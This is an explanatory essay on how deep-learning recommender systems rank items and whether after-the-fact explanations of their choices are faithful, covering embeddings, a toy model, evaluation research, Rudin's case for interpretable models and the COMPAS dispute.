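# Explaining deep-learning recommender systems, and whether after-the-fact explanations are faithful

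## How deep recommenders work and what counts as explaining one

A recommender system, or recommender, scores many items for a user and shows the highest-ranked ones. Recommenders choose the posts in a social media feed, the films on a streaming service's home page and much of what an online shop shows its customers. *Deep Learning based Recommender System* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2018) cited figures that 80 percent of films watched on Netflix came from recommendations, as did 60 percent of video clicks from YouTube's home page.

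Large platforms now build these systems mostly with deep learning, which uses neural networks. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps whose settings, called parameters, a computer adjusts until the output fits past data. Engineers do not write the network's rule for ranking one film above another, and they cannot find it by reading the parameters. Such a model is usually called a black box, meaning that its computation is too complex for a person to follow or that its owner keeps it secret. Users, engineers and regulators still sometimes ask why a system recommended a particular item. Researchers have developed many methods for answering them, but a persistent concern is that an explanation can be convincing and still misdescribe what the model computed.

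### From catalogue to screen

A platform cannot run its best model on every item in the time it has to respond. At the Chinese internet company Tencent, the pool holds tens to hundreds of millions of items, and each stage of the system has tens of milliseconds to respond, according to *TGR* (2026), the company's technical report on its recommenders. The standard solution is a cascade, in which fast models narrow the pool so that slower ones have fewer items to score.

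*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes the typical sequence of steps in a recommender system. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. When a user opens the app, a retrieval stage (also called candidate generation) narrows a pool of possibly billions of items to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. This stage is fast and deliberately over-inclusive. A ranking model then scores each candidate. Many systems finish with re-ranking, which compares the remaining items with one another, for instance to stop one topic from filling the whole screen. Some platforms, including Tencent, add a lighter pre-ranking stage between retrieval and ranking.

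The ranking score is usually a weighted sum of predictions about how likely the user is to react in each of several ways, such as sharing an item or spending a long time on it. The system's operators choose the weights. The sum can also include other signals, such as the credibility of a news source. People in the industry call ranking by predicted reactions "optimizing for engagement". Stray and colleagues define engagement as behaviour in the ordinary course of use that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or someone else, and they add that the match with value is never complete.

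Explaining a video's ranking score alone may not fully explain why the video appeared. Retrieval may have dropped a better candidate before the ranking model could score it, or re-ranking may have moved the video above others with higher scores.

The cascade has been the industry's standard design for about a decade, and companies have begun to rebuild it around the transformer, the kind of network behind large language models. Some want to remove the stages altogether. Lipkina, Tikhonovich and colleagues (2026), in *Gryphon-v2*, report a live test at the streaming service Yandex Music in which one model replaced more than 15 candidate generators, the pre-ranking stage and the final ranker. The model encodes the user's history once, generates short codes that stand for tracks in the catalogue, and then scores those tracks. In the test, the number of active users rose by 1.41 percent. *OneTrans-V2*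 (2026) is more conservative. It keeps retrieval, pre-ranking and final ranking but runs all three as tasks of a single transformer. The social network X has also moved its feed to a transformer that ranks posts by predicted engagement, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (January 2026).

A single network now does the work of what used to be separate components. Having fewer parts does not make the system easier to explain, because engineers could inspect the separate components one at a time. Yandex's final step is still a weighted sum of predicted reactions, with fixed weights, which would be familiar to anyone who had worked on the older systems.

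### How a model arrives at a score

The main input to nearly all of these models is the interaction history, the record of what a user has watched, bought, clicked or liked. In its simplest form it is a table with a row for each user and a column for each item, with a 1 where the user has interacted with the item and a 0 elsewhere. *Neural Collaborative Filtering* (He, Liao and colleagues, 2017) cautions that a 1 does not mean the user liked the item, and a 0 may only mean the user has never heard of it.

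Matrix factorization is the classic way to fill in the gaps. It gives every user and every item an embedding, a list of learned numbers, and scores a pair by the dot product of the two lists:

score(u, i) = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + p_K q_K

Here p₁ to p_K are the numbers for user u, and q₁ to q_K are those for item i. If a user has the embedding (2, 1) and a film has (3, −1), the score is 2·3 + 1·(−1) = 5. Training adjusts all the embeddings until the scores match the recorded interactions as closely as possible. The dot product gives the product of each pair of coordinates the same weight in the sum, and He and colleagues thought this too rigid to capture how people's tastes combine.

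Their alternative, neural collaborative filtering, keeps the embeddings and replaces the dot product with a small neural network. The network joins the user's list and the item's list end to end and passes the result through several layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of its inputs and then applies a nonlinear function, typically ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The last layer turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. Because of the nonlinear steps, the effect of one input can depend on the value of another. It is less clear than it first seemed that the network improves recommendations, because *Neural Collaborative Filtering vs. Matrix Factorization Revisited*, published three years later in 2020, found that a carefully configured dot product largely outperforms it. Dot products also allow fast algorithms to find the highest-scoring items,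 which matters a good deal in retrieval.

A variational autoencoder does not store an embedding for each user. *Variational Autoencoders for Collaborative Filtering* (Liang, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) describes a version in which one network compresses the user's whole row of 0s and 1s into a short list of numbers, with a measure of uncertainty about each. A second network expands the list into a probability for every item in the catalogue. The probabilities must sum to 1, so raising one film's probability lowers those of others. Matrix factorization is a special case in which the second network is linear and the assumption about how the data arise is different.

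Graph networks represent users and items as points and each interaction as a line between them. A user's embedding draws on the embeddings of the films that user has watched, which draw in turn on those of other people who watched them, and so on. *LightGCN* (He, Deng and colleagues, 2020) is a simplified example. At each step it replaces a point's embedding with a weighted sum of its neighbours' embeddings, giving less weight to neighbours that have many connections. It then averages the results over all steps and scores items with a dot product. *LightGCN* removed the nonlinear functions and learned weight tables of an earlier graph model, and accuracy improved by about 16 percent on average.

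Transformers over interaction sequences take account of order, which the row of 0s and 1s throws away. The model SASRec, from Kang and McAuley (2018), in *Self-Attentive Sequential Recommendation*, works like this:

1. It looks up the embedding of each item in the history and adds a second learned list of numbers that marks the item's position.
2. An attention layer turns each item into three lists, a query, a key and a value. For every position it takes the dot products of that position's query with the keys of the same item and all earlier ones, scales them, and converts them into weights that sum to 1. The output is the weighted sum of the values.
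3. A small network with a nonlinear function processes each output.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat in further blocks. The final list at the last position then serves as the user's embedding, and its dot product with an item's embedding is that item's score.

Kang and McAuley point out that after a few blocks, the embedding of the last item is entangled with all the items before it. They added shortcuts past each layer so that the model could still easily use the most recent item. These shortcuts help with accuracy but do not undo the mixing.

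### Why nobody can read an embedding

The first number in a film's embedding need not measure a recognizable quality, such as how funny the film is. The input is often only an identifier, which has no meaning in itself, and any set of numbers that gives good scores satisfies the training objective. In *Explainable Recommendation*, Zhang and Chen (2020) criticize matrix factorization on the same grounds. They argue that its factors have no intuitive meaning, and that telling users an item was recommended because it had a high score hardly explains the recommendation.

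Rotating every user and film by the same amount gives every coordinate a new value but leaves all scores, and therefore all recommendations, unchanged. For example, the user (2, 1) and the film (3, −1) have a score of 5. After a quarter turn, the user becomes (−1, 2), the film becomes (1, 3), and the score is −1 + 6 = 5 again. Any meaning the first coordinate had is therefore changed by the rotation, even though the recommendations are the same.

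*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows that, for some models, rotations are not the only changes that leave predictions intact. Under one common training objective, doubling the first coordinate of every user and halving the first coordinate of every item changes neither the objective nor any prediction. In the example, the user vector becomes (4, 1) and the item vector becomes (1.5, −1), and their dot product is still 5. Another common objective allows only rotations.

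Rescaling, unlike rotation, changes the angles between embeddings. Engineers often judge whether two films are alike by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. Steck and colleagues give a special case in which one permitted rescaling makes this similarity exactly zero for any two different items without changing the model's predictions. An explanation such as "this film is close to one you watched" may therefore depend on an arbitrary result of training that has no bearing on the recommendation.

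Their proofs cover linear models, though they expect deep ones to be as bad or worse. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, partly extends the argument to deep networks. If a layer's output feeds into a linear step, transforming the output by any invertible matrix and applying the inverse to the next set of weights leaves the network's function unchanged. Cain tried this on two trained image classifiers. Their predictions did not change, but the lists of each image's ten nearest neighbours did. The overlap between old and new lists, measured as shared neighbours divided by all neighbours on either list, averaged 0.72 in both experiments. These were not recommenders, but the algebra does not depend on what the network is used for.

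Embeddings may still contain features a person could understand. A network may encode a recognizable feature as a direction that combines many coordinates, and it may encode more features than it has coordinates, so that they overlap. Identifying these features requires a method for finding them and evidence that the model uses what the method finds.

### Two routes to an explanation

Zhang and Chen divide explainable recommenders into two families. In the post-hoc family, the recommender remains a black box, and a separate procedure explains its output afterwards. An interpretable model is designed so that a person can follow how it reaches its output, and the explanation comes from the model itself. Zhang and Chen compare post-hoc explanation to people making a decision and then finding reasons for it, and interpretable models to people reasoning their way to a decision.

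Some of the oldest recommenders are close to interpretable. Item-based collaborative filtering predicts a user's rating of a film from that user's ratings of similar films, weighted by similarity, so the message "similar to films you liked" roughly describes what the system did. Under a recommendation from SASRec, the same message is a post-hoc explanation, which may or may not match the computation. Users can't distinguish the two cases from the message alone; they would have to examine the model.

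Researchers disagree about which route to take. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is the best-known advocate of interpretable models where the stakes are high. But Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone has checked it. They make this point in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on language processing whose vocabulary has spread well beyond that field. Their example is attention. By 2020 several studies had cast doubt on whether attention weights reflect what drives a model's output, even though the weights seem to show which inputs mattered and Kang and McAuley had listed interpretability among attention's benefits.

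### Faithful and plausible

The same paper distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, and most of the later argument depends on this distinction. Faithfulness, which many recommender papers call fidelity, is how accurately an explanation reflects the computation behind the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation. An explanation can have either property without the other.

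Suppose a company trains a text generator on reasons people have written for liking films, and prints its sentences under each recommendation. The sentences will sound sensible because the generator learned to produce sensible sentences, but nothing in that training ties them to the recommender. A faithful explanation could be quite unconvincing by comparison. For example, "this film scores highly because you watched a cookery programme on a Tuesday" may be exactly right about the model.

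Jacovi and Goldberg think explanations that are plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind. They imagine a judge who is told that a model predicts a defendant will reoffend, and who believes the accompanying explanation gives the model's actual reasons. If it doesn't, the judge acts with more confidence than the evidence supports. A misleading explanation for a film recommendation can create the same overconfidence with less harm, but recommenders also handle job advertisements and news.

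Asking people whether an explanation seems good therefore cannot measure its faithfulness. If they understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. Even a measurable benefit to users is little evidence of faithfulness, as Jacovi and Goldberg show with a hypothetical system that highlights words in a text. The system highlights random meaningful words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users quickly learn to trust the answers with nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights are designed not to show what the model relied on.

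Demanding perfect faithfulness would rule out every explanation simpler than the model, because a simpler explanation has to leave something out. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose judging faithfulness by degree, asking how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs and whether that is enough for its purpose. Researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure faithfulness. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls it an open validation problem, because researchers can only test it through proxies and the results vary with the task and the model.

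### A toy recommender

For real systems, nobody knows the right answer to compare an explanation with, so it helps to use a recommender small enough for its whole computation to fit on one line.

A user's history covers three films, A, B and C. Each counts as 1 if the user has watched it and 0 if not. The system must choose between film T and a rival film. The rival always scores 1.5. Film T scores

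A + 2·B·C

and the system recommends T when this exceeds 1.5. The user in question has watched all three films, so T scores 1 + 2·1·1 = 3 and wins.

Film A adds 1 to the score whatever else the user has watched. Films B and C together add 2, but either one without the other adds nothing. For example, B and C could be the first two parts of a trilogy and T the third.

The toy includes the product B·C because deep models often combine inputs this way and simpler ones cannot. In the matrix factorization that Steck and colleagues analyse, a user's embedding is the sum of the embeddings of the items they have consumed. Each film in the history therefore adds a fixed amount to the score of T, regardless of the others, and no choice of fixed amounts reproduces the toy. A neural network needs only one nonlinear unit to reproduce it. When B and C are each 0 or 1, 2·B·C equals 2·max(0, B + C − 1),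 where max(0, x) is the ReLU function used in neural collaborative filtering.

With three films there are eight possible histories:

| Films watched | Score of T | System recommends |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | rival |
| A | 1 | rival |
| B | 0 | rival |
| C | 0 | rival |
| A and B | 1 | rival |
| A and C | 1 | rival |
| B and C | 2 | T |
| A, B and C | 3 | T |

For a catalogue of only 300 films the same table would have 2³⁰⁰ rows, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

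## Choosing the question and the kind of explanation

The toy recommender's entire behaviour fits in a table of eight rows, yet the question of why it recommended film T has more than one correct answer.

A user who asks where T's score came from needs to know that film A contributed 1 and films B and C together contributed 2. A user who asks why T beat the rival needs to know only about B and C, because their combined 2 is more than the 1.5 T had to beat, so the system would have recommended T without A. Someone who asks how the model behaves in general needs to know that it recommends T to everyone who has watched both B and C, and to nobody else. None of these answers explains what the score is meant to predict. The same formula could predict who will click on T, who will finish it or who will renew a subscription afterwards, and the company chose which of these to maximize.

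Researchers have names for most of these questions. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) lists "how", "why", "why not" and "what if" among the types found in earlier work. *Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems* (Radensky, Downey and colleagues, 2021) calls an explanation factual if it gives the reasons for what happened, contrastive if it gives the reasons something else did not, and counterfactual if it describes how something else could have happened. It also separates local explanations, which account for a single recommendation, from global ones, which describe how the system selects items overall.

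### Who is asking

Users mostly ask about an item on their screen, so they need a local explanation, which covers a single recommendation. "Why not" questions often come from people whose work the system left out, such as a musician whose songs are never recommended. Engineers need both local explanations and global ones, which describe the model's behavior across many cases. A bug report may begin with one strange recommendation, but the right fix depends on how the model treats thousands of similar cases.

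Auditors usually care about a recommender's general behaviour. Stray and colleagues cite a review of 62 academic audits of algorithms. Eight examined recommenders, and seven of those looked for distortions such as echo chambers or a narrow range of news sources. Audits of Google News and Apple News found that the apps favoured a handful of publishers, which an explanation of one recommended article could not have shown.

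Regulators often want to know what the company is trying to achieve. The 2020 draft of the European Union's Digital Services Act would have required platforms to disclose the "main parameters" of their recommenders. Stray and colleagues object that it is unclear what counts as a main parameter. The draft presumably did not mean the billions of learned weights. But a real system also has hundreds of interacting components that its operators constantly retune, and most of those settings would mean nothing to an outsider. Source code also reveals little without the content and user data it runs on.

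They describe a more promising proposal, a change log in which operators record the goal of each change, the data they had and what they altered. For example, an entry might record that a team wanted to show better news, knew what share of each outlet's stories fact-checkers had rated false, and moved certain outlets down the ranking. Someone studying only the model could discover that it demotes those outlets, but would have to guess why.

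Radensky and colleagues tested whether local and global explanations help people with different tasks. Thirty computer-science researchers tuned a feed of papers in Semantic Sanity, a recommender that scores papers by weighted terms. The local explanation showed two to four terms that counted strongly towards a particular paper. The global one showed the 80 terms most related to the whole feed. Half the participants used the two versions in turn, and the other half had both at once. Those with both were more confident that they could explain how the feed should change, though the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The results of this study and a controlled follow-up of the same size suggest that having both explanations together is best for working out how to improve the feed, while the global one alone is best for quickly spotting irrelevant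 or missing papers. These are small studies of expert users, and the recommender was a linear model, which is much easier to explain than a deep one.

### Seven aims, and where they conflict

People also want explanations for different purposes. In 2007 the computer scientists Nava Tintarev and Judith Masthoff listed seven, and the field still uses their list. Balog and Radlinski (2020), in *Measuring Recommendation Explanation Quality*, give the definitions:

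- **Transparency:** showing how the system works.
- **Scrutability:** letting users point out the system's mistakes.
- **Trust:** making users more confident in the system.
- **Effectiveness:** helping people choose well.
- **Efficiency:** helping people choose more quickly.
- **Persuasiveness:** getting people to try an item or buy it.
- **Satisfaction:** making the system easier or more pleasant to use.

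Everything on this list is meant to serve or influence users. Engineers have other needs, and Jannach, Jugovac and Nunes (2019) note that earlier work on expert systems also named debugging and education as purposes of explanation.

An explanation written to persuade need not be transparent. Suppose that films A and T have the same star, but that watching A made no difference to the recommendation of T. "Because you watched A" would probably still be the best advertisement for T. In *Measuring “Why” in Recommender Systems*, Chen, Zhang and Wen (2022) write that an explanation meant to sell may have to highlight whatever promotes sales, even if this makes it less accurate about the model. They advise designers to decide beforehand how much of one aim to sacrifice for another.

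Balog and Radlinski use "explanation" only for an honest account of how a recommender works, and "justification" for a plausible reason that may have nothing to do with how it works. *Metrics for Evaluating Explainable Recommender Systems* (2023) similarly distinguishes explanations that motivate a recommendation from those that clarify how the system produced it, and focuses on the first kind.

Persuasion can also lead people to make worse decisions. Researchers sometimes measure an explanation's effectiveness by asking people to rate an item after reading the explanation and again after trying the item. The two ratings should be close if the explanation is effective, but a very persuasive explanation may raise only the first.

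Satisfaction is also an unreliable guide. In lecture slides, Tintarev (2023) describes a 2012 result from her work with Masthoff, in which personalized explanations made users more satisfied but led to worse decisions. The abstract of *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems* says that the aims of explanation can be incompatible, so any evaluation has to specify which aim it addresses. Transparency does not guarantee trust. Stray and colleagues point out that a transparent explanation may reveal behaviour users dislike, in which case it should probably lower their trust.

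Semantic Sanity has a less obvious conflict, between transparency and scrutability. Users could correct the system by adjusting the terms in an explanation, but the most accurate local explanations tended to repeat the same few terms, which left little to adjust. The designers therefore added some randomness to the choice of terms, which gave users more ways to correct the model but made the explanations slightly less accurate.

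Balog and Radlinski ran the broadest test of how the aims relate. They collected the film tastes of 240 people, then asked crowd workers to imagine choosing a film for a friend on a plane. The workers picked films for the participants and wrote 7,340 explanations, each with one of the seven aims in mind. Other workers voted for the best explanations, and 107 of the original participants rated the winners on all seven aims. The ratings for every pair of aims were positively correlated. Those for persuasiveness, trust, satisfaction, effectiveness and efficiency were closely correlated with one another, while those for transparency and scrutability were somewhat less closely correlated with the rest.

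This seems to be weak evidence that the aims conflict, but the ratings record only what people felt as they read, and a reader who likes an explanation may rate it higher on everything. The results for the comparison text, an ordinary film synopsis from a search engine, are more informative. The synopsis gave no reason for the recommendation, yet when participants rated one film at a time, it scored 3.24 out of 4 for trust, while explanations written specifically to win trust scored 2.76. It also had the lowest transparency score of any text in that part of the experiment. The exact figures are imprecise because each average is based on about 30 ratings, but people evidently can trust a recommendation without learning anything about where it came from.

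### How the surveys classify explanations

Most surveys sort explanations by some combination of three distinctions. Each explanation has a place on all three, so the rows below overlap.

| Class | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Accounts for one recommendation | The few terms that counted towards one paper in Semantic Sanity |
| Global | Describes how the model behaves in general | The 80 terms most related to a whole Semantic Sanity feed |
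| Model-specific | Depends on the parts of a particular kind of model | A display of a transformer's attention weights |
| Model-agnostic | Needs only inputs and outputs, so it works with any model | LIME, which varies one input slightly and fits a simple model to the results |
| Built-in | Comes from the recommender's own workings | The Explicit Factor Model, a matrix factorization whose coordinates stand for named product features, such as a phone's screen |
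| Post-hoc | Comes from a separate procedure, after the recommendation | A language model that writes a reason from the item's features |

Whether an explanation is local or global can affect how faithful it is. Radensky and colleagues cite earlier work in which local explanations matched black-box models more accurately than global ones and were less complex. This makes sense, because a simple description is more likely to be right about one recommendation than about every recommendation a model could make.

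The other two distinctions cause more confusion. Zhang and Chen treat "model-agnostic" and "post-hoc" as two names for one class, and so do Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) in *Display Content, Display Methods and Evaluation Methods of the HCI*, a survey of how recommenders present explanations. Many methods are both, including LIME, but a method that explains a finished model by examining its internal activations is post-hoc and not model-agnostic, because it works only with models that have those internals. The difference matters to an outside auditor, who can usually observe a platform's outputs but not its parameters, and so must use model-agnostic methods.

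Attention is hard to classify for a different reason. Li and colleagues discuss attention weights under model-based methods because the weights come from inside the recommender. Zhang and Chen mention attention as a way to explain models that are not interpretable. Both descriptions are reasonable, but neither shows whether the weights reflect what determined the score.

Zhang and Chen's main classification is a grid of what the explanation shows (such as a similar item, a sentence, a highlighted part of a product photo or the names of friends who liked the product) against the kind of model, from nearest-neighbour methods to deep learning. The grid is useful for finding examples, but it lists "post-hoc" as another kind of model, alongside matrix factorization and rule mining. As a result, a paper by Peake and Wang appears in the rule-mining column, even though Zhang and Chen cite it for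 the term "post-hoc". Li and colleagues criticize the field's classifications as disorganized and lacking an agreed hierarchy, and their criticism seems fair.

Knowing what access a method needs and which question it answers is more useful for choosing one than knowing its class.

### What researchers measure

Recommender research has paid a great deal of attention to how users react to explanations. In a review of more than 100 papers, Chen and colleagues argue that explanations elsewhere in machine learning mainly serve the people who build models. Explanations in recommenders are also meant to help users and increase sellers' sales, so researchers measure decisions, clicks and purchases as well. Chen and colleagues treat transparency as a goal for model designers, effectiveness as a goal for users, and persuasiveness as a goal for sellers and other providers. This division seems too neat,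 since a user who wants to correct a recommender also needs to know what it relied on.

Balog and Radlinski cite a large literature review in which transparency was the most common stated purpose of explanations. But the way researchers measure transparency can miss whether an explanation is true. In Balog and Radlinski's own study, participants rated whether an explanation "helps me to understand what the recommendation is based on", and a false explanation could get the highest rating.

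Scrutability has a similar problem. *Whom do Explanations Serve?* (Wardatzky, Inel and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 124 papers containing 158 user studies and found that papers claiming to evaluate scrutability measured whether users felt in control. That feeling is a poor guide to actual control. Stray and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were more satisfied with a system after getting controls whose effects were random. Chen and colleagues use "scrutability" differently, to mean whether changing the explanation would change the recommendations. Their definition is much closer to faithfulness, so a claim that a system scores well on scrutability means little until the reader knows which definition it uses.

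Automated scores aren't necessarily better. Many of the papers that Chen and colleagues survey train a system to write explanations, then count how many words those explanations share with real users' reviews. But such reviews describe what customers thought of a product, not how a recommender chose it. Other papers show a few examples, often pictures of attention weights, which Chen and colleagues warn can be biased because a paper can't show every case. Some tests in the survey at least involve the model, because they remove the features or past items an explanation names and check whether the recommendation changes.

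Wardatzky and colleagues included only papers with user studies, so their collection can't show how many others tested faithfulness by computation, and it is hard to say how lopsided the research is overall. They report that the field has no accepted standard for evaluating explanations, that the studies differed too much for their results to be pooled, and that participants often did not resemble the people who use such systems. In explainable AI more broadly, user studies seem to be the scarcer kind of test. They cite a survey of papers from 2014 to 2020, which found that only one in five tested explanations on users.

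The definitions in use may be part of the problem. *Visualization for Recommendation Explainability* (Chatti, Guesmi and Muslim, 2023) describes explainable recommenders as systems that provide a "human-understandable rationale" for their outputs. Taken literally, this definition requires the rationale to be understandable but doesn't require it to reflect how the system produced the output.

### Explainable from the start, or explained afterwards

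Stray and colleagues compare the two routes only briefly. Their example of a recommender that is explainable by design works with overlapping sets of films. It can explain a choice of film by stating that the user generally dislikes science fiction but makes an exception for stories about space exploration. This explanation describes the rule the system followed, so nobody has to interpret a learned model afterwards. Citing Rudin, they count this as the advantage of the approach. They add that research on explaining deep models is active and "may yet prove fruitful".

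So they see a definite benefit in one route and a possible future benefit in the other, and they do not tell designers which to choose. They also do not compare the accuracy of the two kinds of system, which a company would want to know before giving up a deep model. Zhang and Chen, who are more optimistic, acknowledge that designers may have to trade accuracy for explainability but cite evidence that the two goals need not conflict.

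Stray and colleagues' caution also fits their larger subject, whether recommenders serve human values. A recommender built from readable rules could still be designed to keep people watching for as long as possible. Its rules would show a user why a film appeared, but the user wouldn't know that the company had chosen to maximize viewing time unless the company disclosed it.

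## Deciding whether to explain a black box at all: Rudin's argument

Stray and colleagues leave designers to choose between the two approaches. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, tells them to choose interpretable models wherever the stakes are high. She writes that the paper mainly concerns high-stakes decisions, such as whether to grant bail, and troubleshooting, or finding out what is wrong with a model. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in 2019, and many later defences of post-hoc explanation are replies to it.

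Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that is supposed to reproduce most of what the black box does. Researchers often call this a surrogate model. Some of her objections apply to surrogates but not to every kind of explanation.

### Whether interpretable models predict worse

Rudin calls it a myth that black boxes necessarily predict better, which is the usual reason for keeping them. She finds that when the data form a table whose columns mean something to a person, such as age or income, deep networks often do no better than a short list of if-then rules or logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability.

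Part of Rudin's evidence comes from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms her team tried differed by at most 1 percent. But power engineers could read the simple models and point out mistakes in the data, and correcting those mistakes improved the predictions significantly. She also cites a 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO, which required entrants to build a black box and then explain it. An interpretable model performed just as well and won a prize.

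Other comparisons are more mixed. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 classification tasks from drug research, in which opaque models were more accurate but the loss in accuracy from using an interpretable one was limited. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven tabular datasets with a score on which 1 is perfect. On one dataset, a single decision tree scored 0.787 and XGBoost, a black box that combines many trees, scored 0.815. On another, the tree scored 0.448 and XGBoost 0.638. The paper's own interpretable neural network nearly matched XGBoost on that second dataset, with 0.634, but on a third it scored 0.878 against XGBoost's 0.942. So how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model depends a good deal on the dataset and on which interpretable model is used.

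Rudin would not accept every such comparison. She thinks it unfair to pit a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 against a modern deep network, because older algorithms add rules one at a time and can miss a much better short list. Her group's algorithm CORELS instead searches for the list of rules that minimizes

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

The number λ is the penalty for each rule. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if doing so cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. This search is computationally hard, and other methods share the difficulty. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 tabular datasets and found that those that explicitly optimize for a small model take significantly longer to train. Rudin argues that the extra work is justified in high-stakes settings because a flawed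 model costs more than the time of analysts and computers.

### Why she thinks explanations must be wrong

If interpretable models were less accurate, a company might still prefer a black box with an explanation. Rudin next argues that the explanation cannot be completely faithful. If it were, it would equal the original model, and nobody would need the original. Any explanation simpler than the black box must therefore misdescribe it somewhere.

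Rudin adds that an explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong 10 percent of the time, and that people who cannot tell when it is wrong cannot trust the explanation or the model. This conclusion is too strong, because the 90 percent is an average, and a surrogate model may be reliable for some kinds of input and poor for others. Anyone who can run both models can also check whether they agree on the case at hand.

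But a surrogate can give the same answers as the black box for different reasons, which seems to me the most important point in the paper. Suppose that everyone who has watched films B and C in the toy recommender has also watched a fourth film, D, which the score ignores, and that nobody else has watched D. The rule "recommend T to people who have watched D" then matches the recommender for every user, but it misdescribes how the recommender works and would fail for the first person who watched only D. Rudin suggests calling such rules "summaries of predictions" or "trends", and keeping the word "explanation" for accounts of what the model computes.

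An explanation can also leave out too much. Rudin's example is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a classifier. She shows a photograph of a husky for which the maps explaining "dog" and "flute" look essentially the same. The map shows which parts of the image mattered but not how the network used them. A recommender that highlights films B and C in a user's history has the same defect, because the user cannot tell that neither film would have had any effect without the other.

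Rudin objects that an engineer troubleshooting a black box with a surrogate has two models to debug instead of one. That is true, but one of her own examples suggests that the second model can help. Researchers found that a network for reading chest X-rays was picking up on the word "portable" in the image, which indicated the type of X-ray machine and not the patient's condition. Rudin writes that with an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", this would never have gone unnoticed. An engineer can use a rough explanation as a lead and test it on the black box, so it need not be right every time, but a defendant or a loan applicant usually has no way to run that test.

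### The COMPAS example

Most of these arguments apply to COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica published an investigation of its use in Broward County, Florida. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes a logistic regression that used race, age, sex, criminal record, current charge and later offences to predict which of 6,172 defendants would get a medium or high score. Being black multiplied the odds of such a score by about 1.6. ProPublica reported this to mean that black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get one, other things being equal.

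Rudin treats the regression as a surrogate that used the wrong input. COMPAS includes questions on many topics but, as ProPublica itself reported, none about race. Age and criminal record are correlated with race, so a regression that models their effects incorrectly can attribute those effects to race. The surrogate would then predict the scores fairly well but misdescribe how the company calculates them.

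Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to show that this had happened. The company's documentation describes a formula in which the score falls by a fixed amount for each year of age. If so, the lowest scores at each age, which should belong to people with little or no criminal record, would lie on a straight line. Instead they lie on a curve, which for the general score falls by about 0.056 a year up to age 33 and by only 0.021 a year after 50. After subtracting this curve from the scores, the researchers found that COMPAS did not necessarily depend on race.

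This rebuttal describes ProPublica's regression as linear in age, but ProPublica sorted defendants into age bands of under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. Bands can still mislead, because they treat a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old as the same age, but that is not quite the error alleged. The reconstruction also assumes that the data include people with the lowest possible answers on every part of the questionnaire, and the researchers had no data on the parts about work, education and drug use. The reconstruction is itself a post-hoc explanation of a black box, and Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders cannot verify their hypotheses.

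The dispute over the regression does not affect ProPublica's best-known finding, which came from simple counts. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45 percent of black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants as higher risk. Rudin and colleagues answer this finding separately, by showing that a model that uses only age is as "unfair" by the same measure. So the case does not establish that ProPublica was wrong about COMPAS. It is better evidence for Rudin's complaint about secrecy, since researchers spent years arguing over a question that anyone with the formula could have settled.

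As a replacement, Rudin offers a model that CORELS found in the Broward County data. It predicts an arrest within two years if any of these is true, and otherwise predicts none:

- The defendant is a man aged 18 to 20.
- The defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
- The defendant has more than three prior offences.

She reports that its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS. That is a modest standard, since COMPAS sorted about 65 percent of defendants correctly by ProPublica's counts. But if a company's long questionnaire does no better than three rules, it is hard to see what the courts gain from using it.

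The questionnaire also leaves room for error. Rudin calculates that if clerks mistype 1 percent of answers, more than half of all forms with 130 or more items will contain a mistake. But equivant, which owns COMPAS, states in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 items concern defendants' needs and play no part in the risk score. The documentation that Rudin and colleagues examined supports this, listing 26 questionnaire items and two ages as inputs to the general score. At the same error rate, about a quarter of those scores would be based on at least one mistyped answer, so Rudin's argument still holds but is weaker.

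The COMPAS example has limited relevance to recommenders, mainly because COMPAS is secret and not especially complicated. Rudin herself says it would count as interpretable if its owner published the formula, but a deep recommender would still be a black box if a company published every parameter.

### Whether an incomplete explanation has to mislead

The claim that a faithful explanation would replace the model holds for explanations meant to reproduce the whole model, but many explanations cover less. "The system would not have recommended T if you had not watched B" is exactly true of the user in the toy example, yet nobody could run the recommender from that sentence. It omits film A and every other user, which makes it incomplete but not inaccurate.

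An appendix to Rudin's paper contains much the same idea. She imagines a lending model with hundreds of combinations of conditions, any one of which is enough for a refusal. The lender only needs to show a refused applicant the combination that applies to them, which is a tiny part of the model but a complete reason for the decision. The lender can read this reason directly off the model, whereas with a deep network someone has to find a partial statement and then show that it is true. I think Rudin makes a strong case for demanding evidence, but she doesn't prove that explanations must mislead.

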